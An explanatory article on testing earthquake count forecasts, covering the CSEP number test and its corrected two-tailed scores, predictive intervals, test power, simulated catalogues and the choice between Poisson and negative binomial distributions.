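# Testing forecasts of event counts: the number test, interval coverage and systematic overprediction

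## What a count forecast states and what a test of it can show

A count forecast gives a probability to every possible number of events in a coming period, such as earthquakes in a week, new cases of a disease in a month or storms in a season. Testers wait for the period to end, count the events and check whether a count like that was reasonably likely under the forecast. Most of the methods described here come from seismology. Seismologists cannot predict earthquakes, in the sense of stating definitely whether one will occur in a given place, time span and magnitude range. They can only forecast them. *pyCSEP* (Savran, Werner and colleagues, 2022), a paper on testing software, defines forecasting as giving the probability that such an earthquake will occur. Seismologists' standard check on the total is the number test, or N-test, which checks whether the observed count lies far out in a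 tail of the forecast distribution.

A single test of this kind is fairly easy to interpret. It is harder to interpret a year of weekly forecasts that all pass even though the observed count is lower than predicted nearly every week. Doing so requires some care about what each forecast predicted.

### Windows and distributions

A window is the period, region and event definition for which somebody forecasts and then observes one count, for example all earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in California during one week. The forecast for a window is a predictive distribution, a probability for each possible count. Suppose a forecaster expects three events and uses the Poisson distribution, the usual starting point for counts. The probabilities are then:

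| Number of events, n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of exactly n | 0.050 | 0.149 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| F(n), probability of at most n | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.647 | 0.815 | 0.916 | 0.966 | 0.988 |

The bottom row is the cumulative form, a running total of the row above it. The lower-tail probability of at most one event is F(1), about 20%. The upper-tail probability of at least six events is 1 − F(5), about 8%. Subtracting F(6) instead would leave out the probability of exactly six events. The number test uses these two tail probabilities, called δ1 (upper) and δ2 (lower).

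The Poisson formula gives the probability of n events as P(n) = λⁿ exp(−λ) / n!, where λ is the expected number. It describes events that occur independently at a known rate. λ alone determines the distribution, including its variance, which equals the mean. The standard deviation is therefore 2 when 4 events are expected, or half the mean, and 10 when 100 are expected, or a tenth of the mean. Real earthquake counts often vary more than this, which is called overdispersion. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, found a mean of 8.55 and a variance of 23.73 in a century of Italian five-year counts.

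Many modellers supply only an expected number of events, usually as a sum over small bins of space and magnitude, rather than a probability for each possible count. The spread around that number then has to come from a convention. In the Italian experiment, the participants agreed to use a Poisson distribution. Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, consider Poisson a natural choice when only the mean is available, because it adds the fewest further assumptions. They argue that the restriction to Poisson is no longer justified once a forecast provides more than a mean.

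Other modellers state the full distribution themselves, for instance with a second parameter that sets the spread. A growing number deliver simulated catalogues. They run the model thousands of times, and each run produces one artificial list of earthquakes for the window. F(n) is then the share of lists with at most n events. If 4,100 lists out of 100,000 contain two events or fewer, F(2) is 0.041. Li and colleagues generated 100,000 lists for every month from 2000 to 2023.

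When a forecast fails a test, a modeller who gave a complete distribution is responsible for all of it, including the spread. If the modeller gave only an expected number, that number may be accurate, and the forecast may have failed because the Poisson spread assumed for the test was wrong.

### Clustering and the ETAS model

Earthquakes come in bursts. After a large one, the rate of earthquakes nearby jumps, then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so after ten days it is about a tenth of what it was after one day. Seismologists call the largest earthquake in a sequence the mainshock, those before it foreshocks and those after it aftershocks. Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues point out in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* that nobody can assign these labels until the sequence is over. More than a tenth of the world's earthquakes of magnitude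 6 or above between 1980 and 2019 were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 kilometres.

The epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, ETAS, does not use these labels. In the model, background earthquakes occur at random, and every earthquake, including a triggered one, can trigger others. Larger earthquakes trigger more. The international experts whom Mizrahi and colleagues consulted were reluctant to endorse particular models, but *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, a short account in Eos by the review's lead author, reports that they thought ETAS was a good default.

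The distribution of counts in an ETAS forecast is skewed. Most simulated weeks are quiet, but a few contain an enormous cascade of earthquakes, which pulls the expected number above the typical count. A run of observed counts below the expected number therefore doesn't prove overprediction, because such runs would occur even if the ETAS forecast were correct. The tester has to check where each observed count falls in the whole distribution.

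### A range for the rate and a range for the count

Suppose a forecaster concludes from a long record, with 95% probability, that the underlying rate is between 11 and 13 events per window. This range is a credible interval for the rate, which nobody observes directly. It expresses how well the forecaster knows the rate, not how much counts vary from one window to the next. A count of 7 in the next window therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

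A count should be tested against the predictive interval, the range expected to hold 95% of counts. Even if the rate were exactly 12, Poisson scatter would make this interval run from 6 to 19, which holds slightly more than 95% because counts are whole numbers. Only about a third of the counts would be 11, 12 or 13, so a tester who mistakenly used a rate interval of 11 to 13 would reject a correct forecast about two times in three.

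If the count is Poisson once the rate is known, its total variance is the mean rate plus the variance of the rate. An interval from 11 to 13 for the rate corresponds to a variance of about 0.26, so the total is 12.26 instead of 12, and the predictive interval is barely wider. More data could shrink the rate interval to almost nothing, but the predictive interval for the count would still run from about 6 to 19. But if the forecaster knew only that the rate was between about 4 and 20, the variance of the rate would be near 16 and the total near 28, and a Poisson interval around 12 would be much too narrow.

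A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would cover the true value of a fixed parameter in 95% of repeated samples. With plenty of data, it is often close to the credible interval for the same parameter, and it is just as unsuitable for judging a count.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Werner and colleagues use "95% confidence bounds" both for the range of counts under a Poisson distribution and for the uncertainty of a fitted parameter, which they estimate at 6.49 with bounds of −0.39 and 13.37. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, in the supplement to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, call the range of counts a predictive interval, which is clearer. Bayesian authors often call it a credible interval for the count. Whatever a range is called, it matters whether it refers to the number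 of events or to a rate.

### Consistency and skill

The number test is a consistency test. The tester assumes that the forecast is right and calculates how surprising the observed count would then be. A comparative test compares two forecasts with each other. Eberhard, Zechar and Wiemer (2012), in *A prospective earthquake forecast experiment in the western Pacific*, express the difference as two questions: "How good is each model?" and "Which of two models is better?"

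A forecast can pass the number test by being vague. For example, a Poisson forecast with an expected count of 12 and a forecast that gives equal probability to every count from 0 to 60 would both pass comfortably if 14 events occurred. The Poisson forecast gave that count a probability of 9%, compared with 1.6% for the other, but the test doesn't measure this difference because it checks only whether the count is consistent with each forecast.

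The test is also weak when the expected numbers are small. Jackson, in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, observed that some counts may reject neither of two competing hypotheses. With expected numbers of 5 and 8, and a 5% limit on the relevant tail, it takes ten or more events to reject the 5 and three or fewer to reject the 8, so any count from four to nine rejects neither. With three expected events and a limit of 2.5% in the lower tail, no count can reject the forecast as too high, because even zero events has a probability of 5%.

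Bray and Schoenberg (2013) explain in *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* that ranking forecasts by how comfortably they pass is misleading, because each test assumes a different forecast is correct and the resulting probabilities are therefore not on a common scale. They cite an example from a related test, based on the likelihood of the whole earthquake record, in which the model with the highest likelihood of five also had the lowest p-value.

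The result of the number test also doesn't depend on where earthquakes occur or, once they exceed the threshold for counting, how large they are. A forecast could put every earthquake in the wrong half of California and still pass if the total was right. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer, in *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, therefore treat the test as a check on a model's overall calibration, to be used alongside other measures.

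### Fixing the rules before the events

How strongly a pass supports a model depends on what the modeller knew. In a prospective test, the forecast and the rules are final before the events happen. In a pseudo-prospective test, the events have already happened, but the tester withholds them when fitting the model. Li and colleagues, for example, fitted their model to the earthquakes before a given month, forecast that month, then repeated this for the next month. They regard pseudo-prospective testing as preparation for prospective testing, or a complement to it. The people who designed the model may well have seen the withheld data, even though the model was not fitted to them.

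A retrospective test lacks even that separation. Werner and colleagues warned that the modellers in Italy had typically tuned their parameters on some or all of the earthquakes used in the retrospective test. A pass might then show only that a model can fit the data used to tune it. Failure is more informative because a forecast that cannot account even for those data has a real problem, though the cause may be a software error or a bad catalogue.

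The counting rules need the same protection as the model, as the first case in the history of the number test shows. According to the seismic-gap hypothesis, the next large earthquake is most likely on the stretches of a plate boundary that have gone longest without one. Nishenko's forecast gave each of about 100 zones, mostly around the Pacific, a probability of being "filled" by an earthquake of that zone's characteristic size. In *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1995) checked the first five years. The forecast implied 9.2 filled zones and they found two, a difference too large for chance at the 99% confidence level. They counted zones rather than earthquakes, so a second large earthquake in the same zone did not add to the total.

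Nishenko had not said clearly how far below its characteristic size an earthquake could fall and still count. Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic Gaps and Earthquakes*, repeated the test after ten years. The forecast was for more than 17.5 filled zones, but only five were observed, so it failed again. When they lowered the threshold by half a magnitude unit, the observed number rose to 12 or 13, depending on the catalogue, and the forecast passed the number test. It still failed both of their likelihood-based tests, so lowering the threshold changed the result of the number test without removing the case against the gap hypothesis.

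The choice of rejection rule can also change the result. With 12 expected events, the probability of six or fewer is 4.6%. If six occur, a tester who puts the whole 5% limit on the lower tail rejects the forecast, but one who divides the 5% equally between the two tails does not. Either rule is acceptable, provided the tester chooses it before seeing the count.

Jackson set out the general requirements in a paper for a 1995 colloquium. His example of a testable prediction names the magnitude scale, the depth limit, the catalogue, the date on which to consult it, and the time zone. He allowed no adjustments during the test. For models that update themselves after each earthquake, he suggested writing down the updating rule in advance. He also described the number test in general form, including the version in which the tester counts simulated catalogues.

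The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) project turned this into a public experiment in California. *Earthquake likelihood model testing* (Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2007) set its statistical rules, including a number test defined much as Kagan and Jackson had defined theirs. Modellers had to state expected rates in a common set of bins, using only data from before 2006, and then wait for the earthquakes of the next five years. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) took over the design and extended it to Italy, Japan, New Zealand and the western Pacific. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50,000 daily CSEP forecasts for California, from 25 models, between 2007 and 2018.

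The number test itself had to be corrected. Zechar, Gerstenberger and Rhoades (2010), in *Likelihood-based Tests for Evaluating Space-Rate-Magnitude Earthquake Forecasts*, identified a "subtle flaw" in the version then in use. By 2012, Eberhard and colleagues were summarising each number test with two scores, δ1 and δ2, instead of the single score the RELM testers had used.

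## Computing the number test for one window

The RELM testers scored each number test with δ = F(n), the probability under the forecast of n or fewer events, where n is the number that occurred. A δ near 0 means that a count that low was improbable under the forecast, so the forecast was probably too high. A δ near 1 suggests that it was too low. Testers usually set the significance level, the risk of rejecting a correct forecast, at 5%. If they split this risk equally between the two ends, they reject the forecast when δ is below 0.025 or above 0.975.

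*High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) still uses δ in this form, for a forecast of 33.55 earthquakes. The single score works fairly well for counts of that size but fails completely when the expected number is very small.

### The flaw in the single score

In *Likelihood-based tests for evaluating earthquake forecasts*, the slides of a talk on their 2010 paper, Zechar, Gerstenberger and Rhoades give the example of a forecast of 0.0015 earthquakes. Under this forecast, zero earthquakes is by far the most likely outcome, with a probability of exp(−0.0015), or 0.9985. But if none occurs, δ equals F(0), which is also 0.9985, so the tester rejects the forecast as too low.

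Any earthquake would push δ even closer to 1, so this forecast fails whatever happens. The same is true of every Poisson forecast below about 0.025 events, since exp(−0.025) is about 0.975. A daily forecast for a small region can easily be that low.

The mistake is in the upper tail. Rejecting when δ exceeds 0.975 means rejecting when 1 − F(n), the probability of more than n events, is below 0.025. The tester needs the probability of at least n events. The two probabilities are equal for a continuous quantity, but for a count they differ by the probability of exactly n events, which in this example is nearly all of the probability of at least n.

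Werner and Sornette (2007), in *Magnitude Uncertainties Impact Seismic Rate Estimates, Forecasts and Predictability Experiments*, defined δ slightly differently, as the share of simulated totals smaller than the observed one, and rejected forecasts with δ below 0.05 or above 0.95. Applied to a single observed count, this version fails at the opposite end, when no events occur. No simulated total can be smaller than zero, so δ is 0 and the tester rejects the forecast as too high, however low it was.

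### Two tail probabilities

Zechar and colleagues replaced the single score with two:

δ1 = 1 − F(n − 1), the probability of at least n events

δ2 = F(n), the probability of at most n events

The tester compares each tail probability with half the significance level, which is 0.025 for a 5% test, and rejects the forecast if either is smaller. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) gives the same rule and calls the halved value the effective significance level. If the forecast is correct, each tail leads to rejection at most 2.5% of the time, so the test wrongly rejects the forecast at most 5% of the time.

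In the example with 0.0015 expected earthquakes and none observed, δ1 is exactly 1, because the count cannot be below zero, and δ2 is 0.9985, so the forecast passes. If one earthquake had occurred, δ1 would have been 0.0015 and the tester would reasonably have rejected the forecast as too low.

The two scores overlap, because the observed count belongs to both tails. Since F(n) = F(n − 1) + P(N = n),

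δ1 + δ2 = 1 − F(n − 1) + F(n) = 1 + P(N = n).

The sum is never below 1, so the two scores can't both be small. A program that reports 0.01 for both has a bug. The formula also shows why the old score caused little trouble with large counts. Under a Poisson forecast of 100, the probability of exactly 100 events is only 4%, so δ1 is close to 1 − δ2 and one score contains nearly all the information.

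A small δ1 means that the forecast gave a low probability to so many events, so it signals underprediction. A small δ2 signals overprediction. The two are easy to confuse. Lombardi's *Some reasoning on the RELM-CSEP likelihood-based tests* (2014) describes a small δ1 or δ2 as meaning that the model "overpredicts or underpredicts", which reverses the order. *A combining earthquake forecasting model between deep learning and Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence* (2023) calls them α1 and α2. It is safer to rely on whether the definition uses "at least" or "at most" than on the label.

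Some authors also interpret values far from either tail. Zhong (2025), in *Earthquake Forecasting with ETAS.inlabru*, takes a δ2 below 0.5 as a sign of overprediction and one above 0.5 as a sign of underprediction. This is fine as a rough indication of direction, but it isn't a test, since even a perfect forecast will usually fall on one side or the other. It is also slightly biased toward underprediction, because δ2 includes the whole probability of the observed count. With 0.0015 expected events and none observed, δ2 is far above 0.5, which would indicate underprediction even though the forecast was higher than the observed count.

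### A forecast of 12 events

Suppose a forecaster expects 12 events in a year and uses a Poisson distribution. That number is realistic for earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above. Kagan's *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) reports 560 of them in 46 years, or 12.17 a year.

Before the year begins, the tester fixes the window, the catalogue and the limit of 0.025 for each tail. When it ends, the tester counts the events that meet the definition. If there were six, adding the Poisson probabilities from zero to six gives δ2 = F(6) = 0.046. The sum from zero to five is F(5) = 0.020, so δ1 = 1 − 0.020 = 0.980. Both scores are above 0.025, so the forecast passes, although the count was half the expected number. As a check, the unrounded scores should add up to 1 plus the probability of exactly six events, which is 1.025 here.

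With one event fewer, δ2 would have been 0.020 and the tester would have rejected the forecast as too high. These are the scores around both limits:

| Observed count | δ1 (at least this many) | δ2 (at most this many) | Result at 0.025 per tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.992 | 0.020 | Reject: forecast too high |
| 6 | 0.980 | 0.046 | Pass |
| 12 | 0.538 | 0.576 | Pass |
| 19 | 0.037 | 0.979 | Pass |
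| 20 | 0.021 | 0.988 | Reject: forecast too low |

The flaw in the old score also affected larger forecasts. In the row for 19 events, the old δ would have been 0.979, just above 0.975, so a tester using it would have rejected a forecast that passes under the corrected rule.

The 95% predictive interval for a mean of 12 is 6 to 19, so any count in that range passes. Counts of 0 to 5 and of 20 or more lead to rejection and form the rejection region. If the forecast is correct, the probability of a count in this region is 0.020 + 0.021, or about 4.2%. Narrowing the interval by one event at either end would put more than 2.5% of the probability in that tail.

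A single earthquake separates a pass from a rejection here, and the count may be wrong. Seismologists estimate magnitudes with some error, so an earthquake listed just below the threshold may belong above it. To account for this, Werner and Sornette randomly altered the observed catalogue many times within the likely errors, calculated δ for each version, and applied the rejection limits to the average δ. Zechar and colleagues also perturbed the catalogue repeatedly, with a typical location error of 5 kilometres and magnitude errors drawn from a distribution with a scale of 0.1 to 0.3 units, and checked how much the scores changed. If a substantial share of the altered catalogues contained six events instead of five, reporting a plain rejection would be misleading.

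### Using simulated catalogues

A tester who has simulated catalogues doesn't need a formula for the distribution. Savran, Werner and colleagues set out this version of the test in *Pseudo-prospective Evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS Forecasts During the 2019 Ridgecrest Sequence*. The tester applies the window's definition to every simulated catalogue exactly as to the real one, and counts the events in each. The share of catalogues with at least n events is δ1, and the share with at most n is δ2. Catalogues with exactly n events count towards both, so the two shares add up to 1 plus the share with exactly n.

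A simulated catalogue with no events may leave no trace in a file that lists the simulated earthquakes one after another. The guide to floatCSEP, a program for running CSEP experiments, therefore requires the user to state how many simulations there were. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 simulated catalogues are empty and 3,000 contain one event. If one event occurs, δ2 should be 0.7, but a program that counted only the 6,000 non-empty catalogues would calculate 0.5. The mistake is much worse if no event occurs, because the program would report a δ2 of zero instead of 0.4 and reject the forecast as too high.

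In Lombardi's version, the tester compares the observed count with the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated counts. If the percentiles are the smallest counts at which F reaches 0.025 and 0.975, and the tester rejects the forecast only when the observed count is strictly outside them, the results match those from δ1 and δ2, except when δ1 or δ2 exactly equals the limit. For the Poisson forecast of 12, the percentiles are 6 and 19.

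Shares from simulations are estimates, so they have a sampling error of their own. If the true tail probability is p and there are J independent catalogues, the standard error of the share is

√(p(1 − p) / J).

At p = 0.025, the standard error is 0.016 for 100 catalogues, which is too large to tell whether a score is above or below 0.025. It drops to 0.005 for 1,000 catalogues, 0.0016 for 10,000 and 0.0005 for 100,000. About 3,900 catalogues reduce it to 0.0025, a tenth of the limit.

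The number of simulations needed depends on how close the score is to the limit of 0.025. With 12 expected events and five observed, the exact δ2 is 0.0203. A tester with only 1,000 simulated catalogues would pass this forecast by mistake in about one attempt in six, because 25 or more of the catalogues would happen to have five events or fewer. With 10,000 catalogues, this would happen in about one attempt in a thousand. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024), a benchmark of forecasting models for California, used 10,000 simulations for each daily forecast. That is enough unless the score is very close to the limit, in which case the tester should run more simulations or report that the result is borderline.

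The observed count may still be possible under the forecast when the share is exactly zero. If none of 10,000 catalogues has at least as many events as occurred, the true δ1 could still be as high as 0.0003, since 10,000 catalogues would miss a tail of that probability about 5% of the time. This does not affect the decision at 0.025, but it matters when comparing or combining very small scores.

### How often the test detects a wrong forecast

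The significance level limits how often a tester rejects correct forecasts. The power of the test is the probability of rejecting a wrong one, and it depends on how wrong the forecast is. Zechar and colleagues calculate it by treating one forecast as the truth and testing another against it. For the number test this takes no simulation. The tester finds the counts that would reject the forecast, then adds up their probabilities under the true rate. For the forecast of 12, the power when the true mean is λ is

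P(N ≤ 5 | λ) + P(N ≥ 20 | λ).

If the true mean is 9, so that the forecast is a third too high, the first term is 0.116 and the second 0.001. The test detects the error about 12% of the time. For other true means, again with Poisson counts, the results are:

| True mean | Rejected as too high | Rejected as too low | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.446 | 0.000 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.116 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
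| 12 (forecast correct) | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.349 | 0.35 |

Even a forecast of twice the true mean passes the test more than half the time. The test has an 80% chance of detecting overprediction only when the true mean is about 3.9, less than a third of the forecast.

A pass is therefore weak evidence. The forecast of 12 passes with probability 0.958 if the true mean is 12 and 0.883 if it is 9, so a pass favours 12 over 9 by a factor of only 1.08. Rejection of the forecast as too high is stronger evidence, because it is 5.7 times as likely when the true mean is 9 as when it is 12. The observed count is more informative than the test result alone. For example, 6 events and 13 events both pass, but 6 fits a mean of 9 considerably better than a mean of 12.

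The power to detect overprediction is zero for forecasts below about 3.7 events, such as the earlier forecast of three, because the probability of no events is then above 0.025. Power is much higher when counts are large. With a forecast of 120 and a true mean of 90, the same proportional error as before, a single Poisson window has a power of about 0.8. Pooling several windows can raise the power in a similar way.

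Zechar and colleagues recommend reporting estimates of power, and of stability under catalogue errors, together with the test results. The power of a Poisson number test can be computed in a few lines of code, so there is little reason to leave it out. A reported pass is much more useful if it includes, for example, that the test had a 12% chance of detecting a forecast that was a third too high.

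### One tail or two

A tester who cares only about overprediction could put the whole 5% in the lower tail and ignore δ1. For the forecast of 12, the test would then also reject at a count of six, which would raise the power against a true mean of 9 from 0.12 to 0.21. But a forecast that was too low would rarely fail, and one that was far too low would never fail. The one-tailed rule is therefore a poor general check, because modellers could pass by forecasting fewer events.

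Something similar happened with other tests in earthquake forecasting. The likelihood test, or L-test, starts from the probability that a forecast gave to the whole observed record, calculated bin by bin. The tester calculates the same quantity for catalogues simulated from the forecast and finds the share with a lower value than the real record. In the usual one-sided version, only a very low share leads to rejection, because testers assumed that a high share could only be good.

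Werner and colleagues explain how this lets forecasts that overpredict pass. The more earthquakes a forecast predicts, the lower its expected likelihood. If fewer earthquakes then occur, the real record has a higher likelihood than most of the simulated ones, and the forecast passes trivially. In their Italian experiment, one model predicted more earthquakes than occurred between 1998 and 2002, though not significantly more, and passed the L-test. It failed when they compared the record only with simulated catalogues containing the observed number of earthquakes. Similarly, the number test rejected the California forecast of 33.55 earthquakes during a quiet phase in the early 2000s, but the one-sided L-test could not reject it, even with a share of 0.975 or more.

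Heinrich, Schneider and colleagues (2019) showed in *Validation of point process forecasts* that this is a general defect. They proved that if two forecasts rank the possible outcomes in the same order of probability, the one that spreads its probability more evenly over the outcomes gets a better expected score, whatever the truth is. A modeller can therefore improve their expected score by issuing a vaguer forecast than the one they believe.

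They also ran a simulation with four Poisson models on a grid of 100 cells. The most uniform model predicted 60 events, spread evenly over the cells. The least uniform predicted 45, with a clear gradient across the grid. They generated data from each model in turn and tested all four against it. The one-sided test rejected the even forecast of 60 least often every time. Even when the data came from the model that predicted 45 events, the test rejected that model more often than the even forecast, which had a total a third too high and the wrong spatial pattern.

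They fix this by rejecting the forecast when the share is below 0.025 or above 0.975. As with counts, an unusually high share is as suspicious as an unusually low one, because the share should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecast is correct. With this change, the true model had the lowest rejection rate in every case they simulated.

Heinrich and colleagues direct this argument at the L-test and at two related tests of where earthquakes occur and how large they are. The number test uses both tails, so it does not favour forecasts that are too high. Vague forecasts can still pass it, whereas the two-sided L-test can detect a forecast that is too uniform by its suspiciously high score. For example, a forecast with a mean of 12 would pass the number test with five observed events if the modeller had stated a wide enough distribution around that mean.

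## Choosing the distribution: Poisson, negative binomial or simulation

The Poisson forecast, with an expected number of 12 events, failed when five were observed because the probability of five or fewer was only 0.020. That probability depends on the assumed variance as well as the expected number. In the table, the expected number stays at 12 and only the variance changes. The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter that sets the variance, and the geometric distribution is a special case with a very large variance.

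| Distribution | Variance | 95% predictive interval | δ2 for five events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 12 | 6 to 19 | 0.020 | Reject |
| Negative binomial | 24 | 4 to 23 | 0.072 | Pass |
| Negative binomial | 36 | 3 to 26 | 0.122 | Pass |
| Geometric | 156 | 0 to 46 | 0.381 | Pass |

A variance of 13.3, about a tenth more than the Poisson variance, is already enough for a pass.

Assuming too little spread leads to false rejections. If the counts follow the negative binomial with variance 36, a tester who assumes a Poisson distribution rejects a correct forecast of 12 about 23% of the time, instead of the intended 5% or less. Roughly half of those rejections are for overprediction. If the counts are geometric, the same tester rejects the correct forecast as too high 38% of the time.

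### Two sources of extra variance

Clustering is one reason the variance of a count can exceed its mean. Suppose bursts of exactly three earthquakes occur independently and a forecaster expects four bursts, so the expected count is 12. The number of bursts is Poisson with variance 4, and since each burst contributes three earthquakes, the variance of the count is 3² × 4 = 36. More generally, if clusters occur independently at a known rate and S is the size of a cluster, the variance of the count divided by its mean is the average of S² divided by the average of S. Because cluster sizes are squared, a few big aftershock sequences can account for nearly all the variance.

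An uncertain rate, or one that changes from window to window, has the same effect. The variance of the rate adds to the Poisson variance, so a rate with mean 12 and variance 24 also gives a count variance of 36.

The negative binomial follows from a particular choice for the uncertain rate, the gamma distribution. This is a flexible distribution over positive numbers with two parameters, r and β. Its mean is r/β and its variance is r/β². To get the probability of n events, the forecaster averages the Poisson probability over all possible rates:

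P(n) = ∫ [λⁿ exp(−λ) / n!] × [β^r λ^(r−1) exp(−βλ) / Γ(r)] dλ, for λ from 0 to infinity.

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, with Γ(k) = (k − 1)! for whole numbers. The terms containing λ combine into λ^(n+r−1) exp(−(1 + β)λ), whose integral is Γ(n + r) / (1 + β)^(n+r). This leaves the negative binomial:

P(n) = [Γ(n + r) / (n! Γ(r))] × [β / (1 + β)]^r × [1 / (1 + β)]ⁿ

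The negative binomial distribution has mean μ = r/β and variance σ² = μ + μ²/r. As r grows with μ fixed, the second term of the variance approaches zero and the distribution approaches the Poisson. Solving for r gives r = μ²/(σ² − μ). For a mean of 12 and a variance of 36, r = 144/24 = 6 and β = 6/12 = 0.5. The probability of at most five events is then 89/729, shown as 0.122 in the table.

Kagan (2009), in *Statistical Distributions of Earthquake Numbers*, derives the same formula from clustering. In this model, independent earthquakes produce families of dependent ones, and the total number of earthquakes in a large window follows a negative binomial. A tester therefore can't tell from a negative binomial fit alone whether the extra spread came from clusters or from a changing rate. The difference doesn't affect a single number test, but it matters when a tester combines several windows,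 because a slowly changing rate makes neighbouring counts similar.

The negative binomial is only an approximation. Kagan found that it fitted annual counts in southern California clearly better than the Poisson did, but neither fitted counts in short windows, which cut clusters off and contain too few of them. Counts of the largest earthquakes come closest to the Poisson because few of these earthquakes belong to the same cluster. Extrapolating from the Californian data, Kagan suggested that the Poisson is inadequate for any magnitude threshold below about 6.5. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* later found that counts in two global catalogues had even heavier tails than the negative binomial.

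### Where the variance should come from

One option is to estimate the variance from past counts. Werner and colleagues did this for Italy, where the variance of five-year counts was nearly three times the mean. Four of the twenty counts fell outside the 95% Poisson range, compared with about one expected. They therefore ran each number test twice, first with the agreed Poisson distribution and then with a negative binomial that kept the forecast's expected number but took its variance from the historical record.

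Over five successive ten-year periods, five of the forecasts each failed the Poisson test once, and none of the five failed the negative binomial test. Werner and colleagues warned that this improvement was to be expected, because they had estimated the variance from the same earthquakes they used for the test.

*High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* reports a similar comparison for the forecast of 33.55 earthquakes in five years. The Poisson version failed in 10 of 24 overlapping windows. Some of those windows had too many earthquakes and others too few, so no other expected number would have let it pass in all of them. A negative binomial version with a variance of 368, estimated from counts since 1932, passed in all 24. Its standard deviation is 19, compared with 6 for the Poisson. Here, too, the modellers tested the forecast on data they had used to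 build it.

A tester who uses a historical variance must also decide how to apply it to forecasts with different means. Werner and colleagues gave every five-year forecast the same variance, 23.73. One forecast had a mean of only 2.78 earthquakes, about a third of the historical average, and ten occurred between 1998 and 2002. With a variance of 23.73, δ1 is about 0.08 and the forecast passes. A natural alternative under the negative binomial formula is to keep r fixed, so that the variance shrinks with the mean. The Italian mean and variance give r ≈ 4.8, which implies a variance of about 4.4 for this forecast. δ1 then falls below 0.01 and the forecast fails. Both procedures use the same historical record, so a tester needs to choose between them before the forecast window begins.

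Short records make the estimate unreliable. When Werner and colleagues fitted r to the twenty Italian counts, the 95% bounds extended below zero, though r cannot be negative. A tester also cannot safely multiply the variance for a short window to get the variance for a longer one. Doubling the five-year variance gives 47.5, but the observed ten-year variance was 64.5. Werner and colleagues suggested that neighbouring five-year counts might be correlated, or that the sample might be too small.

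Past counts are the wrong source of variance for short-term forecasts, because they mix quiet weeks with weeks that followed large earthquakes. An ETAS forecast takes recent earthquakes into account, so its distribution should be narrow in a quiet week and wide after a mainshock. Simulated catalogues provide this changing spread directly.

Fitting a negative binomial to the simulations can even do harm. In the Chinese experiment, Li and colleagues found that the simulated counts per cell had power-law tails, with probabilities falling roughly as n^(−2). A distribution with exactly this tail has no finite variance, so the variance calculated from a set of simulations depends heavily on the few largest cascades and tends to grow as the modeller runs more simulations.

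Wherever the variance comes from, the tester must fix it, or the procedure for calculating it, before seeing the count, because widening the distribution afterwards can reverse almost any rejection. In the example, a modeller who saw five events could reasonably argue for a variance of 15 and pass. A wider distribution also makes overprediction harder to detect. If the true mean is 9 and r is still 6, the negative binomial forecast of 12 fails only about 5% of the time, compared with 12% in the Poisson case.

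### The dispute over Poisson tests

The early CSEP experiments collected only expected numbers and tested them with Poisson distributions. Savran and colleagues cite Werner and Sornette as well as Lombardi and Marzocchi (2010) for the main objection, which is that ETAS counts are overdispersed and Poisson tests therefore reject ETAS forecasts too often. Even if the modeller calculated a suitably wide distribution, the test replaces it with a narrow one. Werner and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest for models whose forecasts change with recent activity, such as those that produce daily forecasts.

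Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better*, measured how much worse a forecast scores when a Poisson distribution replaces the simulated one. They tested two versions of the same ETAS model. One used the full distribution of counts in each cell, from about five million simulations, and the other kept only the mean and assumed a Poisson distribution. They scored both by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the observed counts.

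In experiments on an artificial catalogue generated by the model itself, the full distribution scored better than the Poisson version in nearly every period. In California, it scored better in every test period. The Poisson version usually beat a simpler model based on smoothed past seismicity, but in a few one-year tests it only matched that model or scored slightly worse. The full distribution beat the simpler model in every test, by an especially large margin in 1999 and 2010, when major earthquakes triggered many others.

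This is strong evidence that the Poisson assumption distorts rankings of clustered models. It is less direct evidence about the number test, because Nandan and colleagues compared scores in small cells rather than pass rates for regional totals. The Italian and Californian comparisons are more relevant to the totals, although they reuse data.

The Poisson distribution is practical because modellers need to supply only one number per cell, which let very different models enter the same experiment. Werner and colleagues judged that the Poisson results were often good approximations and that false rejections occurred only in borderline cases. The Poisson may be adequate for forecasts of mainshocks alone, but Kagan objects that the procedures for removing aftershocks use mostly ad hoc rules and produce different catalogues.

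The theoretical defence of the Poisson, mentioned earlier, is that it adds the fewest assumptions to a stated mean, but this argument is incomplete. Nandan and colleagues base it on the maximum-entropy principle of choosing the least informative distribution that fits what is known. If the mean is the only constraint, the maximum-entropy distribution for counts is the geometric, the widest in the table above. The Poisson has maximum entropy only under a further assumption, for example that the count is the sum of many independent yes-or-no events, and clustering violates that assumption.

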